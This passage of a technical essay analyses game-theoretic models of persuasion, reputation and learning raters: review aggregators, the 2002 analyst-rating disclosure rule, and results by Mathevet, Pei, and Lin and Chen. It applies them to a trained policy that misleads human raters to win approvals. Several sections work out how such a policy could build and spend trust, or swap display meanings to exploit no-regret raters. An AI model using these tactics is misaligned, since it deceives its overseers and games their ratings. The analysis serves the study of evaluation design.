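| Good or bad rating, lenient test | Misleads on almost half | nearly 0.67 | nearly 0.33 | just over 0.67 |

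If reviews were always right, a full record that supported honesty would give raters perfect accuracy, and no summary could improve on that. When reviews contain mistakes, a summary with a strict test is better for raters than the full record because it avoids most episodes of disbelief. A full record also doesn't guarantee honesty. The second row is as good for the sender as the first, and Best and Quigley warn that a sender in the worse pattern has little incentive to leave it.

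A range of tests benefits both sides compared with a full record. At p = 0.75, a full record with an honest sender gives an approval rate of 0.22 and a rater accuracy of 0.89. A summary that allowed a misleading rate of 1/6 would keep accuracy at about 0.89 and double the approval rate to 0.44, so any stricter test would leave both sides better off than the full record does. The range shrinks as reviews become more accurate. At p = 0.9, raters are worse off than with the full record if the test allows a misleading rate above about 0.06.

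Whoever sets the test decides how to divide the gains. Best and Quigley model an online marketplace that takes a share of its sellers' profits and needs buyers to keep coming back. If buyers readily leave after poor advice, the marketplace sets a strict test, but if they hardly react, it favours the sellers. Employed raters have to keep rating however poor the evidence is, so they would put little such pressure on a company. The company would choose a strict test only if it had its own reasons to want accurate ratings.

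In every row, raters know exactly what scheme to expect from a sender with a good rating. The limit of 1/3 under a full record can change if raters think they may be facing a sender that is inherently unable to depart from its scheme. Raters who learn their responses by trial and error may not reach any of these equilibria.

### The analyst rule of 2002

Best and Quigley look for evidence in the rules for American stock analysts. Brokerages had an interest in recommending shares, often because their investment bankers wanted business from the companies concerned. A rule in *Notice to Members 02-39* (2002) from NASD, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, required every research report to disclose the percentage of the firm's ratings that were "Buy", "Hold" and "Sell", starting no later than September 9, 2002. Best and Quigley report that Buy recommendations fell from 60% to 51% almost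 immediately and to 42% by the following year, and that share prices began to react more strongly to Buy recommendations.

Their interpretation is that clients had previously seen only their own dealings with a broker and had often ignored its advice. Once the overall share of Buys was public, it could work as a budget. A broker would keep its clients' trust if it stayed within that budget and lose it otherwise.

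The timing gives some support to the idea that disclosure mattered. A joint review of the rules by NASD and the NYSE (2005) cites a finding by Barber and three co-authors that the largest single-day change came on Sunday, September 8, the day before the deadline, when Buys dropped from 57% to 53% of all ratings. But the decline had begun two years earlier, after Buys peaked at 74% in mid-2000, and 14 of the 32 percentage points they eventually lost had gone before the second half of 2002. Co-author Reuven Lehavy attributed part of the fall to the economy and the stock market in the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). The published paper, *Buys, holds, and sells* (Barber, Trueman and colleagues, 2006), attributes at least part of the decline to the rule.

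Several other reforms came at about the same time. The same NASD rule stopped investment bankers from supervising analysts and banned bonuses tied to particular deals. In April 2003, ten of the largest banks settled with regulators over conflicts of interest. The disclosure rule applied to every broker, but Madureira (2004) found that the big change was at those ten firms, which downgraded their recommendations aggressively. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that many firms moved from a five-level rating scale to a three-level one after the reforms. This switch alone could alter the share of ratings that count as a Buy.

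It also isn't certain that investors came to trust the recommendations more. Kadan and colleagues found that positive recommendations became more informative, but NASD and the NYSE also describe a study by Leslie Boni in which prices moved less than before when the ten settling firms changed a rating. And it isn't clear that investors had ever ignored brokers in the way the theory suggests. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that the market already discounted advice from analysts with conflicts of interest, even during the bubble of the late 1990s. Those investors seem more like raters who correct for a known bias than raters who alternate between trust and disbelief.

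Even a clean fall from 60% to 42% would be weak evidence for the theory. In Best and Quigley's model of the brokers, clients follow the advice under any Buy budget of up to two thirds, so both figures are consistent with it. Best and Quigley also acknowledge that publishing the exact percentages could have left the market in the same equilibrium or moved it to a worse one.

The Buy share has since risen again. *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013) found an upward trend at 50 large brokers between 2003 and 2011. In June 2026, 59.4% of ratings on S&P 500 companies were Buys and 4.9% were Sells, according to *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies Heading into Q3* (Butters, 2026). That sample covers only large companies, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, but it gives no sign that disclosure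 kept Buys near 42%.

The rule also differed from the review aggregator because the required percentages showed how often a broker said "Buy", not how often it was right. Clients were therefore closer to raters who can count favourable displays but never check them. But the rule also required a chart of each share's price marked with the dates of past ratings, which let a reader judge the broker's record on that one company. Best and Quigley tentatively recommend a different design, with a coarser rating, a budget that depends on how recommendations turn out, and a review period known only to the regulator and the broker. They think this design would probably serve brokers better, but that whether clients would benefit depends on how strict a standard the regulator chose.

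## Trust as a belief about what kind of sender this is

In Best and Quigley's model, raters know how the sender plans to behave. If they aren't sure, a patient sender can do much better, even with a full and accurate record. In the running example, if raters think there is a slight chance that the sender can't depart from a fixed scheme, a patient sender's approval rate can rise from 1/3 to 0.6 or more.

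In economics, a type is a kind of sender that raters think they might be facing. A sender's reputation is the probability raters assign to its being a trustworthy type. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) traces this idea through several earlier models of communication. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the sender is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy whose interests are strongly opposed to the receiver's. The enemy tells the truth until a lie will gain it the most. Since a friend never lies, a single exposed lie proves that the sender is an enemy.

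Bénabou and Laroque (1992) consider a financial journalist with imperfect information. Honest journalists also make mistakes, so readers can't be sure that a false report was a lie. Suppose honest journalists are wrong 20% of the time and dishonest ones 60%. A reader who initially thinks the journalist is equally likely to be honest or dishonest will, after one false report, still see a 25% chance of honesty. A dishonest journalist can therefore mislead readers repeatedly without losing all credibility.

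In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), concern for reputation makes a good sender less informative. A bad sender wants the same action whatever the truth is, while a good sender wants what the receiver wants. But the good sender avoids messages that would make it look like a bad one, and in the end the messages carry no information. A policy in the good sender's position might withhold the favourable display from a supported answer, a behaviour that most of the models so far rule out.

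### A sender that may be fixed

Mathevet and colleagues apply the idea to the prosecutor's problem. Their sender is either a fixed type or a strategist. The fixed type presents every supported answer favourably and misleads on a constant share of unsupported ones. The strategist wants approvals and can imitate the fixed type if that helps to get them. After each episode, everyone learns what the sender showed and whether the answer was supported.

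Suppose the fixed type misleads at a rate of 0.4. Raters believe the sender is the fixed type with probability β, and they expect a strategist to mislead at rate s. They approve a favourable display if the average misleading rate, 0.4β + s(1 − β), is at most 1/2. Even if they expect a strategist to mislead every time (s = 1), they approve as long as β is at least 5/6.

Supported answers don't change β, because both types present them in the same way. After an unsupported answer, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

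- after an exposed lie, 0.4β ÷ (0.4β + s(1 − β));
- after an admission, 0.6β ÷ (0.6β + (1 − s)(1 − β)).

With β = 0.9 and s = 1, one exposed lie cuts the belief to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.78. That is below 5/6, so raters will reject if they expect a strategist to keep misleading every time. To win approval again, a strategist has to admit at least some unsupported answers.

The table shows how far a strategist can go at different levels of trust, and how raters' trust in it changes if they expect it to go that far.

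| Belief in the fixed type, β | Highest s at which raters approve | Belief after an admission | Belief after an exposed lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |

An admission is stronger evidence for the fixed type when raters expect few admissions from a strategist. At a belief of 0.78, one admission raises trust to 0.94 if raters expect a strategist to mislead 86% of the time. If they expect it to mislead half the time, getting back to 0.90 takes five admissions.

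### Building trust and cashing in

Mathevet and colleagues study the equilibrium that is best for the strategist. They combine proofs with computations for base rates from 0.1 to 0.45 and discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. When senders are reasonably patient, their behavior differs across three ranges of reputation.

At very high reputations, the strategist misleads on every unsupported answer, and raters still approve. In the running example, this starts when raters' belief that they face the fixed type reaches a threshold of 5/6 or higher, depending on the sender's patience. When raters expect a strategist to admit nothing, one admission makes them certain that they face the fixed type, and Bayes's rule never revises a belief of exactly 1. The strategist could then win every later approval, whatever the record showed. Misleading instead makes sense only if the strategist already expects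 to win at least 90% of approvals when δ = 0.9, or 99% when δ = 0.99. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal examples of firms exploiting their reputations.

In the middle range, the strategist misleads on some unsupported answers and admits others, and raters strictly prefer to follow the display. The strategist is willing to do either only if the difference in trust between misleading and admitting is worth exactly one approval. If raters expected it to mislead as rarely as the fixed type, they would learn nothing about its type from its record, so their trust wouldn't change and the strategist would have no reason to admit anything. The more often they expect it to mislead, the more each outcome changes their trust. In equilibrium, it misleads just often enough for the difference in trust to be worth one approval.

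At low reputations this is no longer possible. Even when the strategist misleads as often as raters will tolerate, the trust at stake is worth less than an approval. Raters have to punish lies in some other way, usually by switching to a pattern of play less favourable to the sender. If the sender is impatient, raters may also have to ignore some favourable displays, including honest ones. Throughout this range in the running example, an admission raises the belief by a fifth and an exposed lie lowers it by a fifth, so a belief of 0.10 moves to 0.12 or 0.08.

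### Why a little doubt is worth so much

In models without sender types, the disbelief that deters lies also cancels what the sender gains from lying. When types are added, an exposed lie worsens the sender's prospects and an admission improves them. Mathevet and colleagues compare reputation to an inventory that the sender can run down and rebuild, which moves value between the present and the future instead of destroying it.

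The strategist can always copy the fixed type and mislead 40% of the time. Raters may expect worse at first, but they revise their expectations as they see the record, so they can be badly wrong in only a limited number of episodes. Those episodes hardly affect the average payoff of a patient enough sender, which is at least about 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.6 and at most about the commitment value of 2/3. A theorem by Fudenberg and Levine (1992) implies that these bounds hold in every equilibrium and for any initial belief above zero, though a smaller initial belief may require more patience.

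In the sender's best equilibrium, the approval rate approaches 0.63 as patience increases. Mathevet and colleagues show that a very patient strategist misleads at a rate close to 1/2 at almost every reputation, even though the type it imitates misleads less. At that rate, each exposed lie multiplies the odds of the fixed type by 0.8 and each admission multiplies them by 1.2. Nine lies and eleven admissions almost exactly cancel, so the strategist would hold its reputation steady by misleading on about 45% of unsupported answers. Because it is indifferent between lying and admitting, its equilibrium payoff equals what it would get by doing this. That gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.45) = 0.63, an advantage of 0.30, compared with 0.33 under commitment. The result assumes that a strategist misleads more as its reputation rises, which Mathevet and colleagues found in almost all of their computations for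 patient senders.

### Imitating a type too close to the ideal

A sender may gain little from the chance that raters take it for a type that follows almost the ideal committed scheme, such as one that misleads 49% of the time. Mathevet and colleagues prove that, for any fixed level of patience, if the fixed type is close enough to the ideal, the strategist gets little more than 1/3 unless its reputation is already near 1.

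The running example shows why. Until the strategist reaches the range of beliefs where it exploits the rater's trust, admitting is always one of its best choices, so its payoff equals what it would get by admitting every unsupported answer until then. If the fixed type misleads at 0.49, that range starts at a belief of 0.98 or higher, and each admission raises the belief by at most 2%. A sender that starts at 0.5 needs at least 34 admissions, which take about 51 episodes. During that time it wins approval only for the 1/3 of its answers that are supported. Even if it won every approval afterwards, those later approvals would add less than 0.01 to its average payoff with δ = 0.9. If the fixed type instead misleads at 0.4, three admissions can be enough to raise the belief from 0.5 to above 5/6.

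In the computed examples with δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, a strategic sender did better by imitating a type that misled 20% of the time than by imitating one that misled 30%, at every belief up to 0.85. Only a very patient sender does better by imitating the 30% type, which is nearer the ideal.

### How long the reputation lasts

The strategist always misleads more often than the fixed type, so on average its reputation falls. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved more generally that when others have only imperfect evidence of a player's strategy, the player can't permanently keep a reputation for behavior that wouldn't be an equilibrium if they knew its type. Raters have imperfect evidence here because they see each lie but not the probability of lying that the sender chose. Mathevet and colleagues confirm that their model meets the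 theorem's conditions, so raters' belief that the strategist is the fixed type tends to zero.

Trust can take a long time to fall. If the strategist misleads half the time and the fixed type 40% of the time, trust takes about 320 answers on average to fall from 0.9 to 0.1. If the fixed type misleads 49% of the time, the same fall takes about 33,000 answers. A patient sender can therefore get close to the commitment value from a reputation that it will eventually lose. If a policy really does mislead at a fixed rate of 0.4, its reputation rises towards 1 and its approval rate settles at 0.6.

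### Senders that dislike lying

The fixed type in this model always follows its scheme, even when it could gain by departing from it. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, asks whether a reputation can still be valuable if everyone knows that every possible type would mislead a trusting rater. In Pei's model, the sender gains 1 from each approval and loses c each time it lies. Only the sender knows c, which never changes and is always below 1.

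Let C be the highest lying cost that raters consider possible. With a base rate of 1/3, the highest equilibrium payoff of a very patient sender with cost c is

1/3 + (C − c) ÷ (2 + C).

For a sender that can lie at no cost, this gives the following approval rates.

| Highest lying cost raters consider possible, C | Highest approval rate for a sender with no lying cost |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.38 |
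| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| close to 1 | close to 0.67 |

The initial probability of the most reluctant type doesn't appear in the formula, because a patient sender has time to build a reputation for being that type. The most reluctant type can't get more than 1/3, since it has no type more trustworthy than itself to imitate.

Pei constructs equilibria with a long learning phase in which every type sometimes lies, but the most reluctant type does so least often. Admissions raise the sender's reputation and lies lower it. The reluctant type has to lie occasionally, because otherwise a single lie would permanently expose any other type, as happens to Sobel's enemy. Learning stops once raters are certain that they face the reluctant type, or once the sender has lied so often that they can no longer trust it as they did.

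Pei also proves that in equilibria this good for the sender, no type randomizes between lying and admitting throughout. For example, if raters think the lying cost could be 0 or 1, and a sender with a cost of 1 is always willing to do either, that sender must get the same payoff, 1/3, from misleading every time as from admitting every time. A sender with no lying cost could also mislead every time, and would get 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 because it avoids a cost of 1 on two thirds of answers. But a patient sender can't get more than about 2/3 from raters who learn from the record. So a dislike of lying, however strong, can't produce the constant misleading rate that Mathevet and colleagues assume.

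An automated check could penalize a policy for lying by reducing its reward for some misleading displays. If raters thought the penalty might be as high as 0.5, or half an approval, a patient policy that faced no penalty could get a payoff of 0.53. If the company published the size of the penalty, and it was below 1, the policy's payoff could not exceed 1/3, because it could no longer exploit raters' uncertainty about the penalty.

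Pei's model also allows ethical types, whose lying cost is above 1, so that they prefer honesty with a trusting rater. When the sender can only recommend an action, the presence of ethical types can hurt dishonest senders. If some type would never lie, a mildly ethical sender can secure the honest payoff by imitating that type, and will no longer tell the occasional lies that let dishonest senders lie without revealing what they are. If the sender can also send a separate message, there are equilibria in which ethical types identify themselves at the start and the other types do as well as they would if there were no ethical types.

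Pei describes the main result as a proof of concept. It concerns the sender's highest equilibrium payoff and doesn't guarantee that raters and the sender will reach the equilibrium that produces it. Pei (2020) analyzes a similar problem between a seller and its buyers in *Trust and Betrayals*, and acknowledges that models in which every type is tempted to misbehave can't rule out equilibria with low payoffs.

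### Why trust moves in cycles here and not in the score model

In these models, senders repeatedly spend trust and rebuild it, whereas cycling gains them nothing under the slow-moving score of Arcaklioglu and Eksin.

When trust is a score, a detected lie lowers a given score by the same amount whatever raters expected, but when trust is a belief about the sender's type, the drop depends on how often raters expect a strategist to mislead. If trust starts at 0.80, for example, a detected lie lowers it to 0.76 if raters expect a strategist to mislead half the time, and to 0.64 if they expect it to mislead 90% of the time.

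The two results are more compatible than they seem. In the middle range of reputations, the strategist in Mathevet and colleagues' model does equally well by holding raters' trust steady, so letting trust rise and fall doesn't increase its payoff there either. But a steady level can't be part of the equilibrium, because the strategist admits unsupported answers only if outcomes change raters' trust. A sender managing a score can mislead at a steady rate, because the scoring formula rewards admissions whether or not anyone learns from them.

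A sender can always rebuild a lost score, but raters who remember the full record and believe that types never change will eventually become nearly certain that they are facing a strategist.

### When an update replaces the policy but not the trust

In all of these models, the sender's type never changes. In training, a policy is like a fixed type only until the next update, which may change how often it misleads raters. Raters still keep the trust they formed in earlier versions.

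A careful rater would allow for this. Suppose she thinks each update has a 20% chance of replacing the policy's type with a new one, which is equally likely to be the fixed type or a strategist. A belief of β before the update then becomes 0.8β + 0.1 after it. She therefore starts each new version with a belief between 0.1 and 0.9, however good or bad the record of earlier versions is. The lower limit means that every new version has a chance to earn trust. Mathevet and colleagues note that reputation regains a role if types can change, as in Mailath and Samuelson (2001).

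The upper limit of 0.9 isn't low enough to protect her, because she would still approve a strategist's answers even if she expected strategists to mislead every time. If she thought the chance of replacement was 40%, the limit would be 0.8, which is below 5/6. She would then reject the first answers of any new version unless she expected even a strategist to admit that some of its answers were unsupported.

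Now suppose raters don't allow for updates at all and are 95% sure that they face a type that misleads 40% of the time. The only alternative they consider is a type that always misleads. If an update produces a policy that always misleads, two exposed lies lower their belief in the first type to 75%, and they stop approving after about three answers.

These raters may never notice a smaller change. Suppose the update raises the misleading rate from 0.4 to 0.6. A type that always misleads would never make an admission, so the first admission convinces them that nothing has changed. They go on approving every favourable display. The policy's approval rate rises to 0.73, above the commitment value, and the raters are right only 60% of the time, less often than if they rejected everything.

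If raters instead considered a rate of 0.6 as the alternative, they would stop approving once exposed lies outnumbered admissions by eight, which takes about 60 answers on average. A company that updates its policy before raters learn 60 outcomes may therefore never give them time to notice.

Updates also weaken the strategist's reason to admit anything. The strategist gives up an approval now because it expects to benefit from the trust later, but a version that gets no reward for its successor's approvals doesn't benefit from trust that outlasts it. Such a version has little reason to build trust if it lasts only 20 answers, however much its developer cares about the long run.

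Raters could instead attach their trust to the developer, which remains the same across the updates. This requires a type that can stay fixed while behavior changes. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) defines an honest type that announces what it will do in each period and then does it, and observers see whether it kept its word.

In their example, a firm's costs vary, and high quality is worth supplying only when costs are low. If costs are low 70% of the time, a reputation for always supplying high quality can be worth as little as 0.4 per period, because the firm has to keep supplying it when costs are high. A reputation for keeping its word is worth nearly 0.7 in every equilibrium, since the firm can announce low quality when costs are high. By analogy, a developer could announce how often each new version will be misleading, and raters could judge the developer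 by whether its earlier announcements were accurate. Checking a rate is harder than checking a single promise, because it takes many outcomes to tell a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

The guarantee also depends on buyers thinking that the firm occasionally has no choice about what to supply. Without this uncertainty, buyers may suspect any firm that promises high quality. Honest firms then avoid the promise, much as Morris's good sender avoids saying what a bad one would say, and may gain nothing from their reputation for honesty.

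## Raters who learn by trial and error

A rater needs a theory of how senders behave to judge a policy by its likely type or a developer by its announcements. Many raters don't have one. They notice that answers with long reference lists have mostly turned out to be good, approve more of them, and stop if those approvals start to turn out badly. Lin and Chen study a receiver who learns this way. She doesn't know the base rate or the scheme, and she never asks what the sender would gain by misleading her. She only tracks how each verdict has turned out for each kind of display, and favours the verdicts that did well.

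In the running example, a sender facing a rater who learns by trial and error can't get more than its commitment value of 2/3 in the long run. This holds even though the sender knows which answers are supported, may know exactly how she learns, and can change its scheme in every episode after she has settled how she will respond to each display. But the sender can get 2/3 without any commitment, whereas a full and accurate record holds it to 1/3. When raters have more than two verdicts to choose from, some common ways of learning allow a sender to get more than its commitment value.

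### Two standards for learning from experience

Suppose the rater scores 1 for approving a supported answer, −1 for approving an unsupported one and 0 for rejecting either. These scores lead to the same decisions as before. After T answers, she can compare her total with what she would have scored by following one fixed rule throughout, such as "approve the favourable display and reject the unfavourable one" or "reject everything". Her regret is the total for the best such rule minus her own total.

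Write s for the display, a for the verdict she gave, ω for the truth about the answer and v for her score. A rule d assigns one verdict to each display, and her regret is

Reg(T) = the largest value, over all rules d, of the expected sum of v(ω, d(s)) − v(ω, a) over the T answers.

Lin and Chen call this contextual regret, because the display is the context in which she chooses. She is a no-regret learner if Reg(T) ÷ T tends to zero whatever the sender does. She may still be wrong often, because she only has to match the best fixed rule, which also does badly if the displays carry no information.

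Swap regret is a stricter measure. It has the same formula, except that the replacement verdict can also depend on the verdict she gave:

SReg(T) = the largest value, over all rules d, of the expected sum of v(ω, d(s, a)) − v(ω, a).

A rule of this kind could be "whenever I rejected an answer with the favourable display, I should have approved it", which does not change her approvals. To measure regret, she sorts her past answers by display and asks which single verdict would have been best for each pile. To measure swap regret, she sorts them by both display and the verdict she gave, and asks whether a different verdict would have been better for each pile. She is a no-swap-regret learner if SReg(T) ÷ T tends to zero.

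She can meet either standard even if she learns only how her own verdicts turned out, for example by running a separate copy of a suitable learning method for each kind of display. Her worst-case regret then grows roughly with the square root of (number of verdicts × number of displays × T). Ignoring constants, with two verdicts and T = 10,000 answers, the regret is 200 for two kinds of display, or 0.02 per answer, and about 1,400 for 100 kinds, or 0.14 per answer. A policy that keeps producing new kinds of display therefore slows her learning, because she has no record for each new kind.

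Unlike Ko's raters, a no-regret learner can't get stuck in permanent distrust. If a sender misleads on a quarter of unsupported answers, following the display scores an average of 1/6 per answer, while rejecting everything scores 0. A rater who stopped approving for good would therefore build up an average regret of 1/6 per answer. If she learns the truth only about answers she approves, she has to keep approving a few that she expects to be bad to avoid this.

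### What the sender can get with a fixed scheme

Against a no-regret rater, the sender can use a single scheme in every episode and get at least

commitment value − a constant × √(Reg(T) ÷ T).

The sender needs to know how large the rater's regret might be, but not which learning method she uses. If the scheme never changes, her average regret is how much worse her behaviour does on average than the best response to that scheme. When the regret is small, she behaves almost as if somebody had told her the scheme.

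The square root arises because the best committed scheme leaves the rater indifferent between following the display and rejecting everything, so she could reject everything without regret. The sender has to make following the display strictly better for her. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, an earlier draft of this work, Chen and Lin (2023) have the sender be honest in a share m of episodes and follow the committed scheme in the rest, so its misleading rate is (1 − m)/2.

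A larger m costs the sender approvals but also makes the rater's mistakes rarer. If she approves every favourable display, the sender's approval rate is (2 − m)/3. Each favourable display that she wrongly rejects costs her m/(2 − m) on average. With an average regret of δ, she can therefore reject at most a share δ(2 − m)/m of all answers in this way. The sender's guaranteed approval rate is

(2 − m)/3 − δ(2 − m)/m,

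which is highest at m = √(6δ), where it equals 2/3 − 2√(2δ/3) + δ. The published version of Lin and Chen gives the same expression for any base rate μ0 below 1/2, namely 2μ0 − 2√(2μ0δ) + δ.

| Average regret per answer, δ | Best fixed misleading rate | Guaranteed approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

If regret grows with the square root of T, the shortfall from 2/3 shrinks only with the fourth root of T, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many answers. Lin and Chen prove that no strategy can improve on this in general, even one that adapts to the rater's verdicts. For any sender strategy, they construct a no-swap-regret rater who makes as many mistakes as her regret bound allows, all of the kind that hurts the sender most. Real raters are unlikely to err in this worst-case way. At a misleading rate of 0.38, about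 57% of favourably shown answers are supported, and a rater who keeps a simple tally could distinguish that from 50% within a few hundred answers.

The guarantee also requires each verdict to be strictly best for the rater in some cases. Chen and Lin show how it can fail otherwise, using a receiver who gains from one action when it is right and never gains from the other. A company would create this situation if it penalized raters for approving bad answers but never for rejecting good ones. Rejecting everything would then always be at least as good for a rater as any alternative, so she could do it forever without regret. If she did, even a completely honest policy would get no approvals.

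### Why two verdicts hold the sender to its commitment value

The upper limit in the running example comes from comparing the rater with the rule "reject everything", which always scores 0. If the rater's regret is at most R, her total score is at least −R, so she approved at most R more unsupported answers than supported ones. A third of the T answers are supported, so she approved at most 2T/3 + R answers in total, and her approval rate is at most 2/3 + R/T.

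The argument doesn't depend on the sender's strategy, so it holds even if the sender changes its scheme every day or knows exactly how she will respond. It also shows that her accuracy is at least 2/3 − R/T, about what she would get by rejecting everything. She can apply this test with one overall tally of how her approvals have turned out, and she doesn't have to restart it when the policy produces a new kind of evidence.

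Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found a more general reason why two options are safe. They study games in which one player repeatedly faces a learner but has no private information to reveal. When the learner has only two actions, no regret implies no swap regret. If a rater reversed all her verdicts on one kind of display, her gain would equal the gain from approving all those answers plus the gain from rejecting them all. So if neither fixed verdict would have done much better than she did, reversing her verdicts wouldn't have either.

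A rater can follow whatever the record currently favours and still not be a no-regret learner. Suppose she learns the outcome of every favourably shown answer. She counts the supported ones, subtracts the unsupported ones, and approves the next favourably shown answer unless the result is negative. The sender could then mislead her about every unsupported answer while she trusts it and be honest while she doesn't. After losing trust, she rejects the next supported answer, but that answer brings the count back to zero, and the sender can mislead her again. In the long run she trusts the sender half of the time and approves half of all answers. Only a third of those are supported, so she is right 50% of the time and would do better by rejecting everything.

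The opportunistic sender does worse than 2/3 here too, but a sender whose interests are directly opposed to the rater's can benefit from such timing. In an example by Chen and Lin, half of the answers are good, and the sender wants every verdict to be wrong. It reserves one display for answers that alternate between good and bad, starting with a good one. The record is tied before each good answer, so the rater tosses a coin. She approves each bad answer because the record then contains one more good answer than bad. She is wrong on three quarters of the answers with this display and half of those with the other, or 5/8 overall, whereas a committed sender could get only 1/2.

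A no-regret learner avoids this trap by choosing partly at random when the record is close. Small changes in the record then shift the chance of approval only slightly. Lin and Chen note that a learning method must use randomness to guarantee no regret.

### Teaching a meaning and then reversing it

When the rater has three verdicts to choose from, a sender can get more than its commitment value even from a no-regret learner. Lin and Chen prove this with an example in which the sender first teaches the rater what two displays mean and then swaps their meanings.

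The original example uses abstract labels, but it can be read as a rating task. Half of the answers are sound and half are faulty. The rater can accept an answer, reject it, or give no verdict. The sender gains if the rater gives no verdict on a faulty answer, loses if she gives no verdict on a sound one, and gets nothing otherwise.

| Sender's payoff | Accept | Reject | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
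| Sound answer | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Faulty answer | 0 | 0 | 2 |

| Rater's payoff | Accept | Reject | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Faulty answer | −1 | 1 | 0 |

(In place of 0.1, Lin and Chen have a small number that shrinks as the rater's learning becomes more precise. Their printed table also gives the sender −2 when the rater rejects a sound answer. Their proof uses 0, and with −2 the sender's gain below would disappear.)

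The commitment value is 0. If an answer with a given display is more likely to be faulty than sound, a rater who knows the scheme rejects it, and the sender gets nothing. If the answer is at least as likely to be sound as faulty, she might pass it, but then the sender's average payoff is zero or negative.

Suppose a rater judges 4,000 answers. For each display, she keeps a running total of what each verdict would have scored, and she gives the verdict with the highest total for the display she sees. In the first 2,000 episodes, the sender puts display 1 on every sound answer and display 2 on every faulty one. The rater soon learns to accept display 1 and reject display 2, and the sender earns nothing. In the second 2,000 episodes, the sender swaps the two displays.

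| Running totals | Accept | Reject | Pass | Her verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display 1, halfway | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | accept |
| Display 1, after 100 faulty answers | 0 | −900 | 0 | changes to pass |
| Display 1, at the end | −900 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Display 2, halfway | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | reject |
| Display 2, at the end | −900 | 0 | 0 | reject |

After the swap, she keeps accepting display 1 for about 100 answers, until her losses cancel the small gain that accepting had built up. She doesn't then switch to rejecting, even though every answer with that display is now faulty, because rejecting would have been a mistake 1,000 times in the first half and its total takes the entire second half to recover. So she passes on about 900 faulty answers, and the sender earns 2 each time. She also keeps rejecting display 2, although every answer with it is now sound, because the gain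 that rejecting built up in the first half lasts until the end. She loses 1,000 this way, but the sender's earnings don't change.

The sender earns 1,800 over 4,000 episodes, an average of 0.45 per episode. This average approaches 1/2, Lin and Chen's result, as the rater's small reward for accepting a sound answer shrinks towards zero.

The rater's total score is about zero. Within each half, the displays were a perfect guide to which answers were faulty, so a rater who noticed the swap immediately would have scored 2,200. But she has no regret, because each display appeared on 1,000 sound answers and 1,000 faulty ones over the whole period, and no single verdict for either display would have scored more than zero.

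This exploit works against a class of methods that computer scientists call mean-based. Such a method almost never chooses an option whose past total is well behind that of another option. Formally, if one option trails another by more than γT, the method chooses it with probability less than γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as T grows. Many standard no-regret methods fit this description:

- Multiplicative Weights makes an option exponentially more likely as its past total rises.
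- Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds random noise to the totals and chooses the highest.
- EXP3 resembles the first method but works when the learner sees only the result of the option she chose.

Deng and colleagues had already shown that, in some games where a mean-based learner has three or more actions, the other player can earn more than its commitment value, and that the same strategy works against any mean-based learning method. Lin and Chen's example extends this finding to a sender whose influence comes from private information.

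Many rating tasks have more than two verdicts, such as scores from one to five, or a choice between the first answer, the second and a tie. But not every such task is necessarily exploitable. Lin and Chen's payoffs are artificial, and the proof shows that exploitable cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. The sender must also forgo any gain for half of the run to exploit a rater this way, and training that rewards each answer separately wouldn't encourage that.

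### How swap regret exposes the reversal

The rater in the example has no regret but a lot of swap regret. Among the answers with display 1, she passed on about 900, all of them faulty. Rejecting them would have raised her score by about 900. Ordinary regret doesn't include this gain because its calculation doesn't let her change those verdicts without also changing her acceptances from the first half.

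A no-swap-regret rater holds the sender to at most

commitment value + a constant × SReg(T) ÷ T.

To prove this, Lin and Chen treat the display and the verdict that her learning method recommends as one message. For example, "display 1, and you are about to pass" and "display 1, and you are about to accept" count as two different messages. The sender's whole history then amounts to a single average scheme with more kinds of message, however the sender varied its behaviour. Because she has little swap regret, following the recommendation was close to her best response to every message in that scheme. So the sender can't have done much better than a committed sender with the same messages, and extra messages don't raise the commitment value.

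This limit is tighter than the lower one because it has no square root. The sender benefits most from a rater whose mistakes all favour it, and each such mistake still adds to her regret. In the running example, the exact excess is at most δ, the average regret per answer. Lin and Chen's general formula gives a weaker limit of 14δ. Its constant gets larger if one kind of answer is rare, or if some verdict is never much better for the rater than the alternatives, whatever the evidence. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) similarly points out that the other player's payoff can take a very long time to fall to its commitment value.

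The protection depends on two assumptions that may fail for real raters. One is that the rater has no private information. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and other games in which a player can't see a no-swap-regret learner's preferences or circumstances. In those games, the player does much better than its commitment value. A rater has private information if she knows more about some subjects than others or applies her own standard for approval. Stronger forms of learning can restore the limit in such games.

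The other assumption is that the base rate is fixed, but training is supposed to change it. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) independently studied a learning receiver in a world that can change over time. According to Lin and Chen, Jain and Perchet reached similar conclusions about what a sender can secure and its ability to exploit some learners, but with less precise bounds and without the limit for no-swap-regret learners. If the base rate changes, so does the commitment value, and Lin and Chen leave open what the right comparison would then be.

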